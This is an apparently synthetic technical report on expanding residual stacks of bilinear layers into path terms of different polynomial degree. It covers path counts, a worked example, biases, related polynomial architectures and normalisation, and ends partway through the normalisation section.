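# Path expansion of residual bilinear networks into terms of different polynomial degree

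## Bilinear layers, skip connections and polynomial degree

Path expansion rewrites a neural network as a sum. Most modern networks have skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. The network's input can therefore reach the end by many routes, through some layers and past others, and path expansion multiplies out the network until each route has its own term. This fails for most kinds of layer but works exactly for bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of their input. Each term is then a polynomial, and the terms differ in degree, which is the number of copies of the input multiplied together.

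The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs from the numbers inside it. Much of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the vector at each position separately. MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters and have been hard to analyze mathematically. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed using bilinear layers instead, because linear algebra can describe them completely.

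### One output of a bilinear layer

An ordinary MLP multiplies its input vector x by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common choice of function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A bilinear layer has no such function. It multiplies x by two matrices, W and V, multiplies the two resulting vectors entry by entry (the symbol ⊙), and applies a third matrix P:

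y = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

Take a layer with two inputs and a single hidden unit, meaning a single entry in the elementwise product. If the row of W is (1, 2) and the row of V is (3, −1), the unit computes

(x_1 + 2x_2)(3x_1 − x_2) = 3x_1² + 5x_1x_2 − 2x_2²

Every term is a number times a product of two inputs, where an input may pair with itself. The matrix P only adds hidden units together with weights, so each output of a larger layer has the same form:

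y_o = Σ_ij b_oij x_i x_j, with b_oij = Σ_a p_oa w_ai v_aj

Here a indexes the hidden units. The three-index array of coefficients b_oij is the bilinear tensor. Fixing the output o gives a square matrix, which Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) call an interaction matrix in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its entry in row i and column j is the weight of the product of inputs i and j in that output. The tensor is mostly useful for reasoning about the layer, because it is far larger than the weights that generate it. One of the paper's language models uses vectors of 512 numbers and 2,048 hidden units per layer. The three weight matrices of a layer then hold about 3.1 million numbers, while the full tensor would hold 134 million.

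Some of those entries are redundant. In the small example, the interaction matrix has −1 in the off-diagonal position for x_1 times x_2 and 6 in the position for x_2 times x_1. These products are equal, so only the sum of the two entries, 5, affects the output, and 2.5 in each position would give the same function. More generally, any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which equals its own transpose, and an antisymmetric part A, whose transpose is −A. The antisymmetric part never affects the output, because xᵀAx is a number and therefore equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx, and only zero equals its own negative. *CP-MLPs* (Arefin, Heidari and colleagues, 2026) extends this to products of any number of inputs, proving that averaging the coefficients over every ordering of the input slots leaves the function unchanged, since every slot receives the same vector.

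That argument needs both slots to hold the same x. Path expansion will feed a layer two different vectors, so it needs a version of the layer with two separate inputs, and the symmetric choice is

B(u, z) = ½ P((Wu) ⊙ (Vz) + (Wz) ⊙ (Vu))

Swapping u and z does not change B(u, z), and B(x, x) is the original layer. Since B(u, z) equals half of B(u + z, u + z) − B(u, u) − B(z, z), the layer's outputs on single vectors determine B completely. Different weights can still produce the same outputs. For example, exchanging W and V changes no output, and neither does doubling a row of W while halving the matching row of V. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) bases a measure of similarity between networks on the fact that two layers with different weights but equal symmetric tensors compute the same quadratic polynomial.

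Symmetrising also shows that a single hidden unit, with rows w and v of W and V, outputs a difference of two squares, ¼((w + v)·x)² − ¼((w − v)·x)². One unit can therefore produce x_1² − x_2², as (x_1 + x_2)(x_1 − x_2), but x_1² + x_2² requires two units. Arefin and colleagues show that the number of units needed for a single quadratic output is the number of positive or negative eigenvalues of its symmetric interaction matrix, whichever is larger.

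### Why ReLU layers do not split and bilinear layers do

In a network with skip connections, the input to a layer is the sum of the original input and the outputs of any earlier layers. To trace one part of that sum through the layer, a researcher has to split the layer's output according to which parts of the sum produced it.

With ReLU, the weights alone do not give a fixed list of separate contributions, because what each source contributes depends on all the others. Suppose a unit receives 3 from one source and −2 from another. Its output is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, whereas applying ReLU to each source separately and adding the results gives ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. The second source lowers the output by 2 if the first supplies at least 2, by 1 if the first supplies 1, and by nothing if the first is negative.

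For a bilinear layer,

B(a + b, a + b) = B(a, a) + 2B(a, b) + B(b, b)

The layer is still nonlinear, and the middle term depends on both sources, but the equation is exact for every a and b. A sum of n sources gives n terms with one source each, n(n − 1)/2 cross terms with two, and none with more. Three sources therefore give six terms.

Sharkey described the hidden activations of both kinds of layer as Wx multiplied elementwise by a "modifier vector" that depends on x. In a ReLU layer, the modifier consists of ones and zeros and is generally found by running the layer, which doesn't explain the computation. In a bilinear layer, the modifier is a linear function of x. He inferred that bilinear layers build their output features from pairwise interactions between input features, whereas the interactions in standard MLPs appear not to decompose, though he marked this inference as more speculative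 than the algebra. The algebra was enough for him to write a one-layer transformer, including attention, as a sum of paths.

Smoother activation functions do not help. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, observe that elementwise nonlinearities create interactions between input features that are "typically of all orders". For example, SwiGLU, a layer that many current language models use, has the same three matrices as a bilinear layer but passes one of the two factors through the Swish function, z times the sigmoid of z. Arefin and colleagues expand this function as a power series around zero and find that one such layer produces terms of degree 2 and every odd degree from 3 up. With ReLU in place of Swish, the layer computes a different quadratic for each pattern of active units, whereas a bilinear layer computes the same quadratic for all inputs.

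### What the simpler layer costs in performance

The bilinear layer predates interest in interpreting it. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, credits Dauphin and colleagues with suggesting that the activation be dropped from a gated layer, and they traced the idea to a 2007 language model by Mnih and Hinton. Shazeer showed that the bilinear layer performs competitively in transformers trained to fill in deleted stretches of web text. Gated layers have three weight matrices instead of two, so he cut their hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to give every model the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation. Held-out log-perplexity, where lower is better, was 1.677 for ReLU, 1.648 for the bilinear layer and 1.636 for SwiGLU. Repeats of a shorter training run had standard deviations between 0.003 and 0.010. The bilinear layer's 0.029 lead over ReLU is well above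 that range, and its 0.012 deficit to SwiGLU is only slightly above it.

Later comparisons also find that bilinear layers do slightly worse than SwiGLU in language modelling. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer transformers of about 30 million parameters on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories. With equal data, the bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model 1.321. The SwiGLU model needed 6% fewer passes through the data to match the bilinear model's loss. With equal training time, the difference shrank to 0.001 because the bilinear layer takes less compute. They also converted an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, by gradually flattening its Swish function into a straight line during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept Swish.

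Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, compared four-layer transformers on TinyStories and got 1.9065 for bilinear and 1.9042 for SwiGLU, a difference that means little without repeated runs. They also compared image classifiers. On handwritten digits, the bilinear network ended with nearly twice the loss of the SwiGLU one (0.143 against 0.073) at the same accuracy of 97.8%. On pictures of clothing, it had higher loss and lower accuracy (84.6% against 86.8%).

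*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports that a 500-million-parameter model with bilinear MLPs and a modified form of attention needed about 4% more data to match the standard model's loss. Overall, the bilinear layer seems to perform slightly worse than SwiGLU when trained on the same data. Evidence from models trained from scratch stops around 500 million parameters, and nobody has published the comparison at the size of a leading commercial model. Arefin and colleagues, who published the most recent comparison of such layers, describe bilinear MLPs as less common in modern large language models, but their own experiments fit synthetic polynomials and don't test scale.

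### The residual stream and the degree of a stack

A transformer turns each piece of its input text into a vector. Every layer then reads the current vector and adds its own output to it, and the final vector yields the prediction. The running sum is the residual stream, and the addition that lets the old vector through unchanged is the skip connection. For a stack of L bilinear layers, leaving out attention, biases and normalisation for now, the whole network is

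r_0 = x, and r_l = r_(l−1) + B_l(r_(l−1), r_(l−1)) for l = 1, …, L

After one layer the stream holds r_1 = x + B_1(x, x), the input itself plus a quadratic function of it.

A term has degree k if it multiplies k entries of the input, counting repeats. Both 5x_1x_2 and −2x_2² have degree 2, and x_1²x_2 has degree 3. If every term of a function has degree k, multiplying the input by c multiplies the output by c^k, which is easy to test on a running network.

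Without skip connections, h_0 = x and h_l = B_l(h_(l−1), h_(l−1)). Each layer multiplies pairs of entries from the previous layer, which doubles the degree. The entries of h_1 therefore have degree 2, those of h_2 have degree 4, and those of h_3 have degree 8. After L layers, every term has degree exactly 2^L, because no layer adds a constant or passes its input through unmultiplied. Doubling the input of a three-layer stack multiplies its output by 2^8 = 256. With twelve layers, the depth of the smallest GPT-2 model, the degree is 4,096.

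*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) illustrates the same growth in degree by drawing each layer as a device with two inputs, preceded by an operation that copies the incoming vector into both. Drawing each copy separately turns the stack into a binary tree with 2^L copies of x at its leaves and the same weights at every node of a given level. All the copies on a level hold the same values, so the network evaluates each level only once and can compute a polynomial of such high degree in L layers. Reading the polynomial term by term loses this saving. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg traced a two-layer digit classifier from its outputs back to its inputs in this way, but noted that the number of directions to inspect at the first layer grows exponentially with depth. They judged the procedure by itself unlikely to be useful for very large models.

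Without skip connections, a stack of L bias-free bilinear layers can only produce terms of degree 2^L, so it cannot compute x_1x_2x_3 or return x_1 unchanged. Skip connections make both possible. The second layer receives x as well as B_1(x, x), so it can multiply the two to produce cubic terms. After L layers, the residual stream can contain terms of every degree from 1 to 2^L, and different combinations of layers may have produced the same product of inputs. The network adds all of these terms into one vector. Path expansion separates the sum to show which products of inputs make up the output and which layers produced them.

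## How skip connections turn the stack into a sum of paths

Sharkey wrote out the expansion of a transformer with one bilinear layer and left deeper ones as "lengthy exercises for the reader". With attention set aside, the two-layer case is short. After the first layer, the residual stream holds

r_1 = x + B_1(x, x)

The second layer turns this into

r_2 = r_1 + B_2(r_1, r_1)

Substituting the first line into the second gives

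r_2 = x + B_1(x, x) + B_2(x + B_1(x, x), x + B_1(x, x))

As before, a bilinear layer splits over a sum of two vectors into a term for each and a cross term:

r_2 = x + B_1(x, x) + B_2(x, x) + 2B_2(x, B_1(x, x)) + B_2(B_1(x, x), B_1(x, x))

A path is a way for the input to reach the output, and its path term is the polynomial it contributes. The first term, x, comes from the direct path, which skips both layers. The next two terms come from paths that pass through one layer and skip the other. In the fourth term, layer 2 multiplies the original input by the output of layer 1. This term has a coefficient of 2 because x can enter either slot of B_2, and the two resulting paths contribute equally since B_2 is symmetric. In the last term, both slots receive the output of layer 1.

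The fourth term is cubic, so the degrees in r_2 are 1, 2, 3 and 4, not only powers of two. Without skip connections, the two layers would compute only the last term.

A third layer multiplies out in the same way. With Q_l as shorthand for B_l(x, x), and f_k for the sum of all terms of degree k, the first four degrees are

f_1 = x

f_2 = Q_1 + Q_2 + Q_3

f_3 = 2B_2(x, Q_1) + 2B_3(x, Q_1) + 2B_3(x, Q_2)

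f_4 = B_2(Q_1, Q_1) + B_3(Q_1, Q_1) + B_3(Q_2, Q_2) + 2B_3(Q_1, Q_2) + 4B_3(x, B_2(x, Q_1))

and the list continues up to f_8. Each f_k is a degree component of the network. The 4 in the last line arises because layers 2 and 3 each have two slots that could receive x.

The same terms also come out of a Taylor series. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, expand a residual network whose layers F_l can be any smooth functions, each multiplied by a number λ:

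r_L = x + λ Σ_i F_i(x) + λ² Σ_(i<j) F_j′(x) F_i(x) + terms in λ³ and higher powers

F_j′(x) is the matrix of derivatives of layer j, which turns a small change in the layer's input into the resulting change in its output. If a bilinear layer's input changes from x to x + v, its output changes by 2B_j(x, v) + B_j(v, v), so F_j′(x)v is the part linear in v, 2B_j(x, v). The λ² terms are therefore 2B_j(x, B_i(x, x)), the cubic terms found above. For general layers the series is infinite, and Dherin and Munn describe the terms beyond second order as significantly harder to interpret because they involve all the higher derivatives. A bilinear layer is quadratic in its input, so its derivatives beyond the second are zero. The series for a bilinear stack is therefore finite, and for two layers its last term is λ³B_2(B_1(x, x), B_1(x, x)).

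### Paths with branches

Earlier work on residual networks treated a path as a chain. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, gave each path a binary code with one digit per layer, 1 if the path enters the layer and 0 if it skips it. A network of n layers then has 2^n paths. They obtained this picture by substituting each layer's input into the next, which for two layers gives

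y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))

The last term still contains a sum, and most nonlinear layers do not distribute over sums. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* that the number of terms in this unrolling grows only linearly with depth, and that the exponential count applies to gradients, the derivatives used in training. If every layer is a matrix A_l, the output does split into separate terms. Two layers give (1 + A_2)(1 + A_1) = 1 + A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1, and L layers give 2^L terms.

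Expanding a bilinear stack requires no adjustable weights or remainder, but Chen and colleagues use both for other layers. They approximate the layer around each part of its input separately with truncated Taylor series, average these approximations using the weights, and put whatever is left over into the remainder. The remainder generally does not vanish, however many orders the series includes, though in their experiments the expansion's output could point in nearly the same direction as the original network's.

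However, a binary code is not enough to identify a path through a bilinear stack. Three of the six paths through two layers enter both layers: B_2(x, B_1(x, x)), its mirror image B_2(B_1(x, x), x), and B_2(B_1(x, x), B_1(x, x)). All three would have the code 11. In the first two, one input to layer 2 has passed through layer 1 and the other has skipped it. In the third, both inputs have passed through layer 1, so the path uses that layer twice.

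The right picture is a tree with copies of x at its leaves and the output at its root. A skip connection passes one branch on unchanged, and a layer joins two branches into one. More exactly, the only path through zero layers is x itself. A path through l layers is one of two things:

- a path p through the first l − 1 layers, which the skip connection carries past layer l, with the same path term as before;
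- an ordered pair (p, q) of paths through the first l − 1 layers, which layer l joins, with path term B_l(p's term, q's term).

By induction, the network exactly equals a finite sum of its path terms for every input. Suppose r_(l−1) is the sum of the terms of all paths through l − 1 layers. Since B_l is linear in each slot, B_l(r_(l−1), r_(l−1)) equals the sum of B_l over every ordered pair of those terms. Adding r_(l−1), which the skip connection carries forward, gives the term of every path through l layers exactly once.

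The full binary tree of a stack without skip connections is still one of the paths. The others replace some of its joins with straight branches. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* obtains the lower degrees differently, by appending a constant 1 to the input. The paper describes lower degrees as necessary because real problems often depend on them and a network restricted to degree 2^L generalises poorly.

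### Degree and the number of layer uses

The degree of a path term is the number of leaves on its tree, which is always one more than the number of times the path uses a layer. A path of degree k begins as k branches at the leaves and ends as one at the root. Each layer use reduces the number of branches by one, and skips leave it unchanged, so the path contains exactly k − 1 layer uses.

The count includes repeated uses of the same layer. B_2(B_1(x, x), B_1(x, x)) uses layer 1 twice and layer 2 once, so it has three uses and degree 4. The term B_3(x, B_2(x, B_1(x, x))) also has degree 4, but it uses three different layers once each. Degree is therefore a poor guide to how many different layers a term uses. A term of degree 8 needs at least three layers, since each layer can at most double the degree, and may use as many as seven. The term of highest degree uses the last layer once, the one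 before it twice, and so on back to the first layer, which it uses 2^(L−1) times. The total is 2^L − 1 uses, one fewer than the term's degree of 2^L.

In Dherin and Munn's expansion, each use of a layer contributes one factor of λ. In a bilinear stack, a term of degree k therefore has a factor of λ^(k−1), so grouping terms by power of λ is the same as grouping them by degree.

A term of degree 3 requires two layer uses, and the second must read the output of the first. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) tested whether ten-layer transformers could infer a cubic function from examples in the input, without changing any weights. It compared ordinary bilinear layers with bilinear layers that could compute new features only from the original inputs. The restricted model failed to learn the cubic function effectively. The restriction removes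 every tree in which one bilinear layer feeds another, leaving features of degree at most 2. The path structure predicts this failure, but the transformers also had attention, so the experiment does not isolate the bilinear stack.

### How many paths there are

Let N_L be the number of paths through L layers. A path either skips the last layer, in which case there are N_(L−1) possibilities, or joins an ordered pair of shorter paths there, which gives N_(L−1)² more:

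N_L = N_(L−1) + N_(L−1)², with N_0 = 1

Because B_l(p, q) equals B_l(q, p), mirror images contribute the same polynomial. Merging them replaces the N² ordered pairs with unordered ones, so the number of merged terms is M_L = M_(L−1) + M_(L−1)(M_(L−1) + 1)/2. Each merged term has a factor of 2 in its coefficient for every join whose two branches differ, as in the formulas for f_3 and f_4 above.

| Layers | Highest degree | Paths | Paths with mirror images merged |
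|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,806 | 230 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,263,442 | 26,795 |

Both sequences were already known from other problems. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the first under *a(n) = a(n-1)^2 + a(n-1), a(0)=1* as the number of ordered trees in which every node has at most two branches and all leaves are at the same level. It lists the merged counts under *A006893* as the number of "1-2 rooted trees".

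According to the OEIS entry for the first sequence, N_L lies just below 1.5979^(2^L), so the logarithm of the count doubles with every layer. For twelve layers, the number of paths has 834 digits. Merging mirror images reduces it to 529 digits, which is still too many paths to list. Chen and colleagues suggested that separating their expansion by degree might reveal a super-exponential number of paths in residual networks, but left the question to future work. The recurrence shows that the number is super-exponential for bilinear stacks.

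Running the network does not require listing the paths, and a suitable forward pass can obtain the degree components without listing them either.

To count the paths of each degree, replace each path by a power of a symbol t, with one factor of t for every copy of the input. Joining two paths adds their degrees, which is what multiplying powers of t does. The counts are then the coefficients of a polynomial P_L(t) with

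P_L(t) = P_(L−1)(t) + P_(L−1)(t)², and P_0(t) = t

One layer gives t + t². Two layers give t + t² + (t + t²)² = t + 2t² + 2t³ + t⁴, whose coefficients add up to the six paths found earlier. For three layers, the coefficients are 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 8, 4 and 1, for degrees 1 to 8. OEIS's *A122888* lists the coefficients for more layers. Its row for four layers begins 1, 4, 12, 30, 64 and peaks at 302 paths of degree 9.

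The same entry gives a compact notation for paths. It lists the layer numbers in a row, reading the tree from left to right, with each layer's number between those of its two branches. B_2(B_1(x, x), B_1(x, x)) becomes 121, and the direct path becomes an empty string. A path of degree k gives a string of k − 1 numbers. The only rule is that a larger number must appear between any two copies of the same number, because two uses of the same layer can only be combined at a later layer. Through three layers, the strings of length three are 121, 131, 232 and the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3. Their total, nine, is the coefficient for degree 4.

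These strings also give formulas for the number of paths at low degrees. A stack of L layers has one path of degree 1, L paths of degree 2 and L(L − 1) of degree 3. At degree 4 there are L(L − 1)(L − 2) strings with three different numbers and L(L − 1)/2 of the form 121. With twelve layers the counts are 1, 12, 132 and 1,386, so only 1,531 paths have degree 4 or less. Most of the others have far higher degrees. The average degree over all paths is about 57% of the maximum, or roughly 2,350 for twelve layers.

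Dherin and Munn gave a lower bound of "n choose k" for the number of terms with k layer uses in a network of n layers. For four layers this gives 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. The true counts for a bilinear stack start 1, 4, 12, 30 and 64 and continue up to fifteen uses, mainly because a path can use the same layer on several branches. Dherin and Munn argued that the growing number of terms makes the output of a deep network explode unless something limits it. The path counts make that plausible for bilinear stacks, but the size of the output also depends on the terms' sizes and whether they cancel.

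### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, a and b. Layer 1 adds the product ab to the second coordinate of the residual stream. Layer 2 adds the square of the second coordinate to the first. Starting from (a, b), the stream becomes

r_1 = (a, b + ab)

r_2 = (a + (b + ab)², b + ab)

The first output coordinate is therefore a + b² + 2ab² + a²b². Its four parts come from four of the five terms in the general formula. The remaining term, B_1(x, x), contributes only to the second coordinate.

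| Part of the first output | Source | Degree | Value at (2, 3) | Value at (0.2, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | direct path | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| b² | B_2(x, x) | 2 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 2ab² | 2B_2(x, B_1(x, x)) | 3 | 36 | 0.036 |
| a²b² | B_2(B_1(x, x), B_1(x, x)) | 4 | 36 | 0.0036 |
| Total | | | 83 | 0.3296 |

At (2, 3), degrees 3 and 4 supply 87% of the output and the direct path supplies 2%. At (0.2, 0.3), the direct path supplies 61% and degree 4 supplies 1%. The weights are the same in both cases, but dividing the input by 10 divides the parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and 4 by 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Which degree matters most in this network therefore depends on how large its inputs are.

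Shrinking the layers has the same effect on the shares as shrinking the input. If both layers' outputs are multiplied by λ = 0.1, the four parts at (2, 3) become 2, 0.9, 0.36 and 0.036, ten times the values in the last column. In general, multiplying every layer's output by λ gives the same result as multiplying the input by λ and dividing the final output by λ. Dherin and Munn tested such scaling on ordinary residual networks as a replacement for normalisation. They found that λ = 1/n kept training stable with n layers but lowered test accuracy, and that 1/√n recovered much or all of the lost accuracy. In a bilinear stack, a smaller λ would shift the output towards the lower degrees, unless the weights or inputs grew to compensate.

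Percentages can also mislead when terms have different signs. At (−2, 3), the four terms are −2, 9, −36 and 36, and the output is 7. The degree-3 and degree-4 terms cancel, so removing both would leave the output unchanged, but removing only the degree-4 term would change it to −29.

### What the function determines

The degree components depend only on the function that the network computes. If the input is multiplied by a number c, the output becomes

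f(cx) = c f_1(x) + c² f_2(x) + c³ f_3(x) + …

For a fixed x, this is a polynomial in c, and two polynomials that agree for every c have the same coefficients. Two networks with the same outputs for all inputs therefore have the same f_1, f_2 and so on, even if they differ in depth or in every weight.

The argument requires agreement on all inputs, or at least at enough different scales. On restricted data, terms of different degrees can be indistinguishable. For example, if every input is 0 or 1, then x_1² equals x_1, so the linear term can replace the quadratic one without changing any output on that data.

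Each degree component also has a unique set of coefficients if they are symmetric in all their input slots. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* takes this from a classical result called polarisation, which matches polynomials whose terms all have the same degree one to one with symmetric tensors. But fully symmetric coefficients no longer show which path produced a term. In the worked example, 2ab² arises when layer 2 multiplies b, which skipped layer 1, by ab, which layer 1 produced. In the path term's coefficients, every entry with a in the skip connection's slot is zero, which shows that a never arrived by that route. The symmetric tensor for 2ab² loses those zeros because it has the coefficient 2/3 for each of the three positions that a could occupy. A layer that formed b² followed by a layer that multiplied it by a would contribute to the same cubic coefficient. The paper symmetrises one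 layer at a time, partly because symmetrising across the whole network would destroy the tree.

Path terms therefore depend on how the network divides its function among its layers. The degree-2 part of the output depends only on the sum of the B_l. Suppose that, on input (a, b), layer 1 adds sb² to the first coordinate and layer 2 adds (1 − s)b². Neither layer uses the first coordinate as input, so the layers do not interact, and the network computes (a + b², b) for every s. With s = 1, the whole b² term comes from layer 1. With s = 100, the path terms are 100b² and −99b², both much larger than the b² they add up to.

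Skip connections do remove a different ambiguity, the choice of coordinates for the vectors passed between layers. In a stack without skip connections, these vectors can be rewritten in new coordinates without changing the output, as long as the next layer's weights undo the change. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* notes that a residual stream fixes the coordinates because it carries the original input through every layer. But the freedom to choose s remains, since changing s moves work between layers without changing any coordinates.

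Higher degrees often narrow the choice. For two layers, f_3(x) = 2B_2(x, B_1(x, x)), so moving part of B_1 into B_2 leaves f_2 unchanged but usually changes f_3. Degree 3 is also the lowest degree at which the order of the layers can matter. If we swap the two layers in the worked example, the network first adds b² to the first coordinate and then adds the product of both coordinates to the second. The output is then (a + b², b + ab + b³). The components of degree 1 and 2 stay the same, but the cubic component changes from 2ab² in the first output to b³ in the second.

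## Biases, normalisation and other departures from the pure expansion

The stack expanded so far has no biases or normalisation, but most trained networks have at least one. A network with biases is still a polynomial, although a term's degree no longer determines how many layer uses produced it. Normalisation makes the network non-polynomial, as do most other nonlinear operations.

### Biases as a constant input

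A bias is a learned constant that a layer adds after multiplying by a matrix. A bilinear layer can have one in each factor, P((Wx + p) ⊙ (Vx + q)). Pearce and colleagues absorb both biases into the matrices by appending a 1 to the input and an extra column to W and V. The longer input is a sum of two vectors: x with a 0 appended, and a constant vector c that is zero except for its final 1. If x now stands for the first of these, the layer computes

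B(x + c, x + c) = B(x, x) + 2B(x, c) + B(c, c)

The three terms are quadratic, linear and constant in x. For example, with biases of 1 and −2, the hidden unit from the start of the report becomes

(x_1 + 2x_2 + 1)(3x_1 − x_2 − 2) = 3x_1² + 5x_1x_2 − 2x_2² + x_1 − 5x_2 − 2

In a stack, the skip connections carry the appended 1 through every layer, so the recursion is the same as before except that it starts from r_0 = x + c. Each leaf of a path now holds either x or c, and only the leaves with x count towards the degree. For a path with m constant leaves,

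degree = layer uses + 1 − m

Suppose that layer 1 of the earlier two-layer example adds (a + 1)b to the second coordinate instead of ab. The stream after layer 1 is then (a, 2b + ab), and the first output is a + 4b² + 4ab² + a²b². Without the bias, it was a + b² + 2ab² + a²b². The bias raises the coefficient of b² from 1 to 4, although layer 2, the only layer that adds to this output, is unchanged. Layer 2 alone contributes b², paths that use each layer once contribute 2b², and a path that uses layer 1 twice and layer 2 once contributes another b². These paths all have degree 2, but they involve one, two and three layer uses respectively.

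Biases add as many paths as an extra layer would. The recurrence for the number of paths is unchanged but starts from 2 instead of 1, which gives 6 paths for one layer, 42 for two and 1,806 for three. One of these paths is c itself, which only contributes to the appended coordinate. For two layers, the counts for degrees 0 to 4 are 6, 15, 14, 6 and 1. The direct path, which is the only source of linear terms in a network without biases, is now one of 15. The highest degree still has a single path, because all its leaves must hold x.

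The linear component is still easy to write down. Let k_l be the residual stream after layer l when x is zero, and let A_l be the matrix that turns a vector v into 2B_l(k_(l−1), v). Then

f_1(x) = (1 + A_L) … (1 + A_2)(1 + A_1)x

This is the expansion of a linear residual network, with 2^L chains instead of trees. Each A_l depends on the biases but not on x.

A skip connection also produces a linear term, but without a learned constant and always with a coefficient of 1. It adds no constant term, so a stack with skip connections and no biases maps zero to zero. A biased layer could copy its input without a skip connection by using one hidden unit per coordinate to multiply x_i by 1. In Pearce and colleagues' model with 512-dimensional vectors, this would use a quarter of a layer's 2,048 hidden units.

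Measuring inputs from a different zero point, such as their average, also produces lower-degree terms. If the average is 10 and x = 10 + u, then x² = 100 + 20u + u². For u between −1 and 1, the linear part reaches 20 and the quadratic part never exceeds 1. A term that is quadratic in x can therefore be almost linear in u, the input's deviation from its average.

Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because doing so did not harm performance. The exception was a classifier that had to decide whether an image of a digit closely resembled either a particular "1" or its photographic negative. This requires a threshold, which is a constant. Without biases, the model used quadratic patterns in place of the threshold, and these generalised poorly. Pearce and colleagues also report that training often fails to use the constants that biases provide, even though biased layers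 can in theory represent every binary logic gate.

### Architectures that mix degrees on purpose

Researchers in computer vision were combining terms of different degrees before anyone proposed bilinear layers for interpretability. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Factorized Bilinear Models for Image Recognition*, gave each degree its own weights within a single layer, whose outputs have the form

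y = b + wᵀx + |Fx|²

The linear term wᵀx is unrelated to a skip connection or to the constant b. The quadratic term is a squared length, so it can't be negative, and a single output therefore cannot equal x_1x_2.

Chrysos, Moschoglou and colleagues (2020), in *Π-nets*, built image generators and classifiers as polynomials of their input z. Their simplest recursion is

x_n = (U_n z) ⊙ x_(n−1) + x_(n−1), with x_1 = U_1 z

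Each step multiplies by the original input again, so the highest degree rises by one per step instead of doubling. The skip connection preserves the lower degrees, and after N steps the result contains every degree from 1 to N. Another version has no skip connection and gets its lower degrees from a learned constant β_n:

x_n = (A_n z) ⊙ (S_n x_(n−1) + β_n)

Here β_n multiplies A_n z, which starts a new linear term at every step. A third version combines the two and was used for image classification.

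When one such polynomial feeds the next, their degrees multiply. Chrysos and colleagues tested this on ResNet, a standard image classifier with skip connections, after removing its activation functions. Their quadratic block computes

z + Cz + (Cz) ⊙ z = z + (Cz) ⊙ (z + 1)

The right-hand side is a bilinear layer with a skip connection and a bias of 1 in one factor. The skip connection and the bias both contribute linear terms. Over ten runs per setting on two sets of small photographs, accuracy fell as the degree of each block rose from 2 to 5. Eight blocks of degree 3 already make a polynomial of degree 6,561. Overfitting was the suspected cause of the drop in accuracy, but a detailed study was left for later.

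Terms of different degrees in a Π-net share weights, as in a residual bilinear stack, where B_1 contributes to f_2, f_3 and f_4. In *Augmenting Deep Classifiers with Polynomial Neural Networks*, Chrysos, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2021) argued that this sharing saves parameters but reduces expressive power. They proposed blocks with separate matrices for each degree, but a term of degree N then needs N + 1 new layers, which they thought might make degrees above four impractical.

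A tensor train is a chain of small weight tensors that multiplies N feature vectors together, so all its terms have order N. Chen, Pan and Dong (2021), in *Residual Tensor Train*, wanted a single model to hold interactions of several orders, from linear upwards. Apart from a small change at the last step, their recursion is

y_n = W_n(y_(n−1), x_n) + y_(n−1) + V_n x_n

The skip connection keeps earlier terms without multiplying them by x_n, while the linear connection V_n adds new terms that contain only x_n. With three feature vectors, this gives terms in x_1, x_2, x_3, x_1x_2, x_1x_3, x_2x_3 and x_1x_2x_3. N feature vectors give 2^N − 1 terms, far fewer than the paths of a bilinear stack, because each vector can enter a product only once. Without the skip connections, only x_3, x_2x_3 and x_1x_2x_3 remain. With a single output, the expansion is a Volterra series, a classical way to model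 nonlinear systems.

"Order" has a different meaning for Zhang, Li and colleagues (2016), in *PolyNet*. Their basic unit computes

x + F(x) + F(F(x))

where F is a small convolutional network with nonlinear activations. An identity connection supplies the first term and a branch with one copy of F supplies the second. The order of a path is the number of copies of F along it, and the output is not a polynomial of the input. If F were a bilinear layer without biases, the unit would have terms of degree 1, 2 and 4 but no cubic term. Two ordinary residual layers that both used F would compute x + F(x) + F(x + F(x)) instead, and the cross term in the last part would be cubic. Zhang and colleagues chose their design for accuracy. Their largest network reduced the error rate on the ImageNet photograph collection from 4.9% to 4.25%, where an error means that the correct label is missing from the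 top five guesses.

### Normalisation

Repeated multiplication makes large values grow quickly, so designers usually add something to limit them. Li and colleagues put a tanh function, which keeps values between −1 and 1, before each of their quadratic layers. Chrysos and colleagues used normalisation in all their Π-nets. Transformers typically normalise the residual stream before each layer reads it. One common method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root mean square,

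s(x) = √((x_1² + … + x_n²)/n)

and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Without the gains, a bilinear layer then adds B(r, r)/s(r)² to the stream instead of B(r, r).

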